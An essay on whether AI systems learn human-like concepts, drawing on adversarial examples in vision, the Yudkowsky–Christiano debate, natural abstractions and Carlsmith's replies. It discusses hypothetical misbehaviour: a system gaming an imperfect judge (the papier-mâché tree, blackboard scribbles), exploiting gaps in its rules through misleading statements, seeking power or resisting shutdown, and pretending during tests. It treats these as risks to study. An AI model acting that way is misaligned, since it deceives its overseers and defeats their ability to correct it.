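Adversarial examples and metamers show that vision models have not yet matched human concepts on unusual images. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether better training could change that, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes their exchange. Yudkowsky expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. He meant inputs that seem typical of the training distribution but that the network treats in ways its designers didn't intend. He didn't think any achievable amount of computing power would remove them.

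He also set a deadline. By the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, he predicted, Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, would not have found a competitive training method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. (He added that he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively.)

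Christiano guessed that the smallest network that classifies every slightly altered photograph correctly is larger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, and so needs more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Some evidence supports Christiano. Adversarial training generally requires a larger model, because the network has to classify correctly every altered image within a set distance of each photograph. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) also finds a clue that the squiggles may be removable in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, where changes designed to fool a network changed what people saw. Yudkowsky's prediction about timing has held up so far. Companies are openly trying to build human-level AI, and researchers were still disputing the cause of adversarial examples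 in 2026.

The two predictions also differ in scope, so both could turn out to be right. Christiano was talking about altered versions of natural images, while the first premise covers anything a system might encounter or produce. Yudkowsky was talking about squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and withstanding those is harder than withstanding the attacks researchers know how to run.

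One commenter on the essay doubted that every category has a boundary regular enough to learn. A tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so successful and unsuccessful plans may be mixed together at every scale. Another commenter replied that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that failing to approximate it on artificial plans is a limitation of the tools. Visual categories are probably easier to learn, since most small changes to a picture of a cow leave it a picture of a cow.

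### Concepts that any learner might find

A more general reason for optimism is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will arrive at much the same concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction.

Let X be the complete state of an object, down to its atoms. Noise drowns out most of these details, so they make no difference to anything far away. An abstraction is a function f(X) that keeps only the details that matter far away. For example, an astronomer predicting a planet's orbit can treat the star as a single point with a mass, and the same summary works for every other distant object.

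"Cow" may be a summary of this kind. Knowing that an animal is a cow helps to predict what it eats, what noise it makes and what its young will look like. Knowing that it stands on sand helps with almost none of this. Separating the animal from its background is therefore much more useful to a learner that has to predict many things about cows than to a classifier that only has to produce the label. On this view, the grass rule results from narrow training, and broader training should make it less common. That fits the finding that models with varied training data better match people's judgments of which things are alike.

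In its strong form, the hypothesis is that all capable learners will find the same set of concepts. Feather and colleagues' metamers are evidence against this, at least for the networks they tested, because other networks usually couldn't recognise them. In a weaker form, the hypothesis is that learners choose from a limited stock of useful concepts, so a machine is likely to have concepts close to human ones. Which concepts a learner chooses still depends on its experience. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, though they would acquire one quickly in a snowy country. A system much more capable than people might also move on to better concepts, as physicists did when they replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics.

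*Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) raises a different doubt, using trees as its example. A model that learns from what people write and photograph has to predict what people will call a tree. The most useful thing for it to learn is the test people apply, which a good enough fake tree passes. But people mean to refer to actual trees, including whatever they would discover about them by studying biology. This concept is less useful for predicting people, so the model may never learn it. If someone then trains the model on human approval, it can earn approval by replacing a real tree with a papier-mâché one.

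The essay's author allows that the concept of an actual tree might be easy to extract from the rest of what the model knows, and this possibility is a large part of his remaining optimism. The problem hardly arises for a drawing of a face, which only has to look right. Wentworth thought the things people care about were at least 85% likely to be natural abstractions, but he was less certain about human values themselves.

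### Does a capable system look for its own mistakes?

Even a concept with many errors may be safe if the system never encounters the cases where it fails. In the argument, search and change are the two reasons to expect that the system will encounter them.

Search is dangerous when a system tries to get the highest score from an imperfect judge. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard. In one version, the boy cares only about how she would rate his plans. He notices that she rates plans involving the gym slightly higher because she has a crush on the gym teacher, so he starts spending time there. When he becomes far more intelligent, he finds that strange scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. In the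 other version, the boy cares about working hard, so he has no reason to look for the scribbles, because making them isn't hard work.

Turner concludes that the trouble comes from the design and would remain even if people wanted something simple. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he writes that nobody knows how to write a score that is safe to maximise, even for making diamonds or moving a strawberry. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, these simple goals should be much easier to score safely. He calls a score that is safe to maximise "robust grading", and thinks building one is extremely hard and unnecessary.

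Turner (TurnTrout) argues that an exact match is unnecessary because values influence decisions and needn't be what a system maximises. One student may care a little more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably do well at school. Turner sketches a planner that starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and accepts the first one it expects to lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

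A rough calculation shows how much the planner's design could matter. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 choices at each, there are 10²⁰ plans. Suppose one plan in a billion would fool the system's concept of a diamond. A planner that compares every plan will find 100 billion of these, and will choose one if it scores higher than the best plan for making real diamonds. A planner that runs Turner's procedure for 100 rounds considers no more than 500 plans. If its suggestions are no more likely than average to fool the system, the chance that any of them would is about one in two million. Turner adds that a system able to think about its own thinking would avoid plans that it expected to fool it, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds.

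It is uncertain whether powerful systems will work this way. In the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one participant couldn't think of any reinforcement learning design that might scale up to strong general AI without searching for adversarial inputs to its own value function, but another disagreed. Turner's planner also selects plans by a score, so it is safer only to the extent that it considers fewer and more ordinary plans. People may want a powerful system because it can consider more.

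A more serious limitation is that reflection protects whatever concept the system has. If its concept of a diamond also includes a certain kind of cut glass, the system will treat making that glass as making diamonds, and reflection won't reveal an error. Turner's argument is a good reply to the claim that a system must exploit every flaw in its own concepts, but it doesn't show that those concepts will match human ones. Turner agrees that the values of a superintelligent system matter a great deal.

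A system can also meet strange cases without searching for them. A farm machine that moves the herd to new pasture in the dunes will encounter hundreds of cows on sand because of its own sensible decision. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would have more options.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), thinks this is plausible but avoidable. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it new powers. They could also keep training it on the work it actually does. If they checked a random sample of its tasks, the unchecked tasks would look just like the checked ones, so the system would not have to generalise to anything new. This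 would help with dangers that arise one task at a time, but the sample could still miss rare situations.

### Recognising a bad option or finding the best one

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly as a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his summary, the book argues that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, that the world such a system would like best would be almost worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system could create that world.

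This version doesn't depend on a near miss such as forgetting boredom. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current technology is too crude to get that close. He expects a system to get parts of what people value roughly right on the training distribution, but the maximum of those parts to lie somewhere very different from where people had hoped.

Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as possible would lead to a worthless world. But he objects that people don't have to build a system with such a goal. They can aim for one that follows instructions and refuses certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown. He thinks that task tolerates more error.

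Carlsmith supports this by comparing the task of choosing a picture that contains a cat with the task of choosing an option that fits a common-sense reading of some instructions. Adversarial examples show that image models do the first task in a partly non-human way, yet he considers them reliable enough for real use, even on many unfamiliar pictures. A system with strange motives might also be reliable enough at the second task.

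Carlsmith expects that producing the most cat-like image possible requires a much closer match to the human concept than recognising an unusual cat, because it pushes the concept to its extreme. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If each AI uses its concept only to reject dishonest actions, the schmonest one may be safe too. Honest people also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, and that alone is no reason to expect any of them to lie in an emergency.

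Results from vision support the distinction itself. Ordinary networks that classify most photographs correctly produce noise when someone searches for the image with the highest score. (Asking a chatbot for the most cat-like picture gets a normal cat, as Carlsmith mentions, but he leans towards the search as the better test.)

Evidence from vision models gives less support to the claim that such systems are reliable on unfamiliar inputs. This evidence is mixed, and Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on it. D'Amour and colleagues' networks did far worse on familiar objects in varied settings than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Newer models do better, but their performance still depends on how the new pictures differ from the training pictures, so no single verdict covers all unfamiliar inputs. Carlsmith recommends experiments that train a system on one set of options and test it on others.

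Carlsmith also argues that strange behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. A confused classifier gives a wrong label, but nothing makes its mistakes favour the most harmful label. To argue from alien motives to catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that the system goes wrong in the situations that matter, and that it does so by seeking power. Carlsmith thinks their book mostly leaves this out. He knows of arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless world, but of no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules for refusing actions lead to a takeover.

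A system with a goal may end up exploiting gaps in its own rules. Suppose its goal is to earn money for its owner and one of its rules is not to lie. If lying would be the easiest way to earn the money, the system will look for the next easiest, which may be a misleading statement that its concept of a lie doesn't cover. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. If there are ten harmful ways to reach the goal and the rules have an independent 0.1% chance of missing each one, the chance that they block all ten is 99%. With 10,000 ways, the chance of blocking them all is less than 0.005%. A vision model that only labels pictures doesn't seek out the cases its categories get wrong.

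An audience member raised a similar objection when Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay in December 2025. Image classifiers learn but don't search, the questioner said, and a search against one quickly finds its errors. Two people who agree about everyday cases may also disagree badly about the strange options a thorough search turns up. Carlsmith agreed that search is a reason to worry, but answered that refusing an action is more like classifying it than like maximising anything, so the problem might be less severe, provided that the rules block enough of the neighbouring strategies. He also wants developers to limit what a system can do, which would reduce the number of strategies available to it.

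### Errors that people can fix afterwards

Christiano distinguishes between low-stakes and high-stakes situations. When the stakes are low, a single mistake does little harm, and developers can correct the system after they notice a problem. If each mistake of some kind does harm c, and developers need to see k of them before they find and fix the cause, the total harm is about kc, however many times people use the system afterwards. Face generators improved in this way. When the stakes are high, even one mistake does unacceptable harm, no matter how well the system performs on average.

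The difference changes what counts as a good error rate. A system that makes a catastrophic mistake once per million decisions on average has a 63% chance of making at least one over a million decisions. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 million realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low.

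Researchers have tried to train for this kind of reliability on a harmless substitute for catastrophe. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes a project on a text-writing program, in which the substitute was any passage that introduced an injury. His team hoped to use adversarial training to prevent such passages whatever the input. They trained a classifier to recognise injuries and left the writing program unchanged. If the classifier flagged a passage, the program could generate new ones until one passed.

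Even a very good filter leaves some risk. Suppose 10% of passages introduce an injury, and the classifier misses one in a thousand of those and wrongly rejects 20% of the harmless ones. Then 0.01% of all passages introduce an injury and are accepted, while 72% are harmless and accepted, so about one accepted passage in 7,200 contains an injury. Drawing more passages doesn't raise this rate, because the program takes the first acceptable passage rather than the highest-scoring one. That rate would be excellent for a story-writing program, but if the injuries were real catastrophes, a million accepted passages would contain about 139 of them.

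The premise that nobody will correct the error in time assumes that the first serious error is also the last. Carlsmith doubts this for systems of intermediate ability. Seizing power might be difficult and likely to fail, so the system would have a reason not to try, and people would have a chance to respond. If some copies behaved badly on unusual inputs, people could use the other copies to help fix the problem.

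These hopes are reasonable, but copies of a model share the same criterion, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all. Correction can also be slow. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* worried that researchers had taken a decade or more after noticing adversarial examples to get models to rely on shape nearly as much as people do. The commenter added that if early powerful systems have the wrong values, a solution ten years later may not help much. And nobody ever notices some errors, like the fake tree that everyone accepts as real. Experiments on image models can't reveal how much time people will have, which depends mainly on how they deploy these systems and how well they monitor them.

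### Knowing a concept without caring about it

A common objection is that a machine can have the right concept but not act on it. Carlsmith's phrase for this is "the genie knows but doesn't care". A genie may understand exactly what someone meant by a wish and still grant it in a disastrous way. Carlsmith draws the same distinction when he defines "human-like motivations" as motivations built from human concepts. By that definition, an AI that turned everything into paperclips would have human-like motivations, as long as the objects it made were what people call paperclips.

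Carlsmith thinks a model that understands a concept is still more likely to care about it. Natural selection couldn't give early humans the goal of passing on their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training, before developers start to shape the models' behavior, so these concepts can become part of their motives. This is a plausible reason for hope, but the experiments on vision don't test it.

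The objection affects good and bad results from vision differently. A system whose concept of a cow includes grass will neglect cows on the beach, however much it cares about cows. A concept that matches the human one removes one obstacle but leaves open whether the system will care.

Some vision models show a simpler gap between having information and using it. For example, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained overlooked altered details it could apparently detect. The researchers could tell that training had narrowed this gap because they knew the right answers and had no reason to think the model was hiding anything. Nobody suspects an image classifier of behaving well only during tests, so even perfect accuracy at recognising cows would be no evidence about whether a more capable system was pretending.
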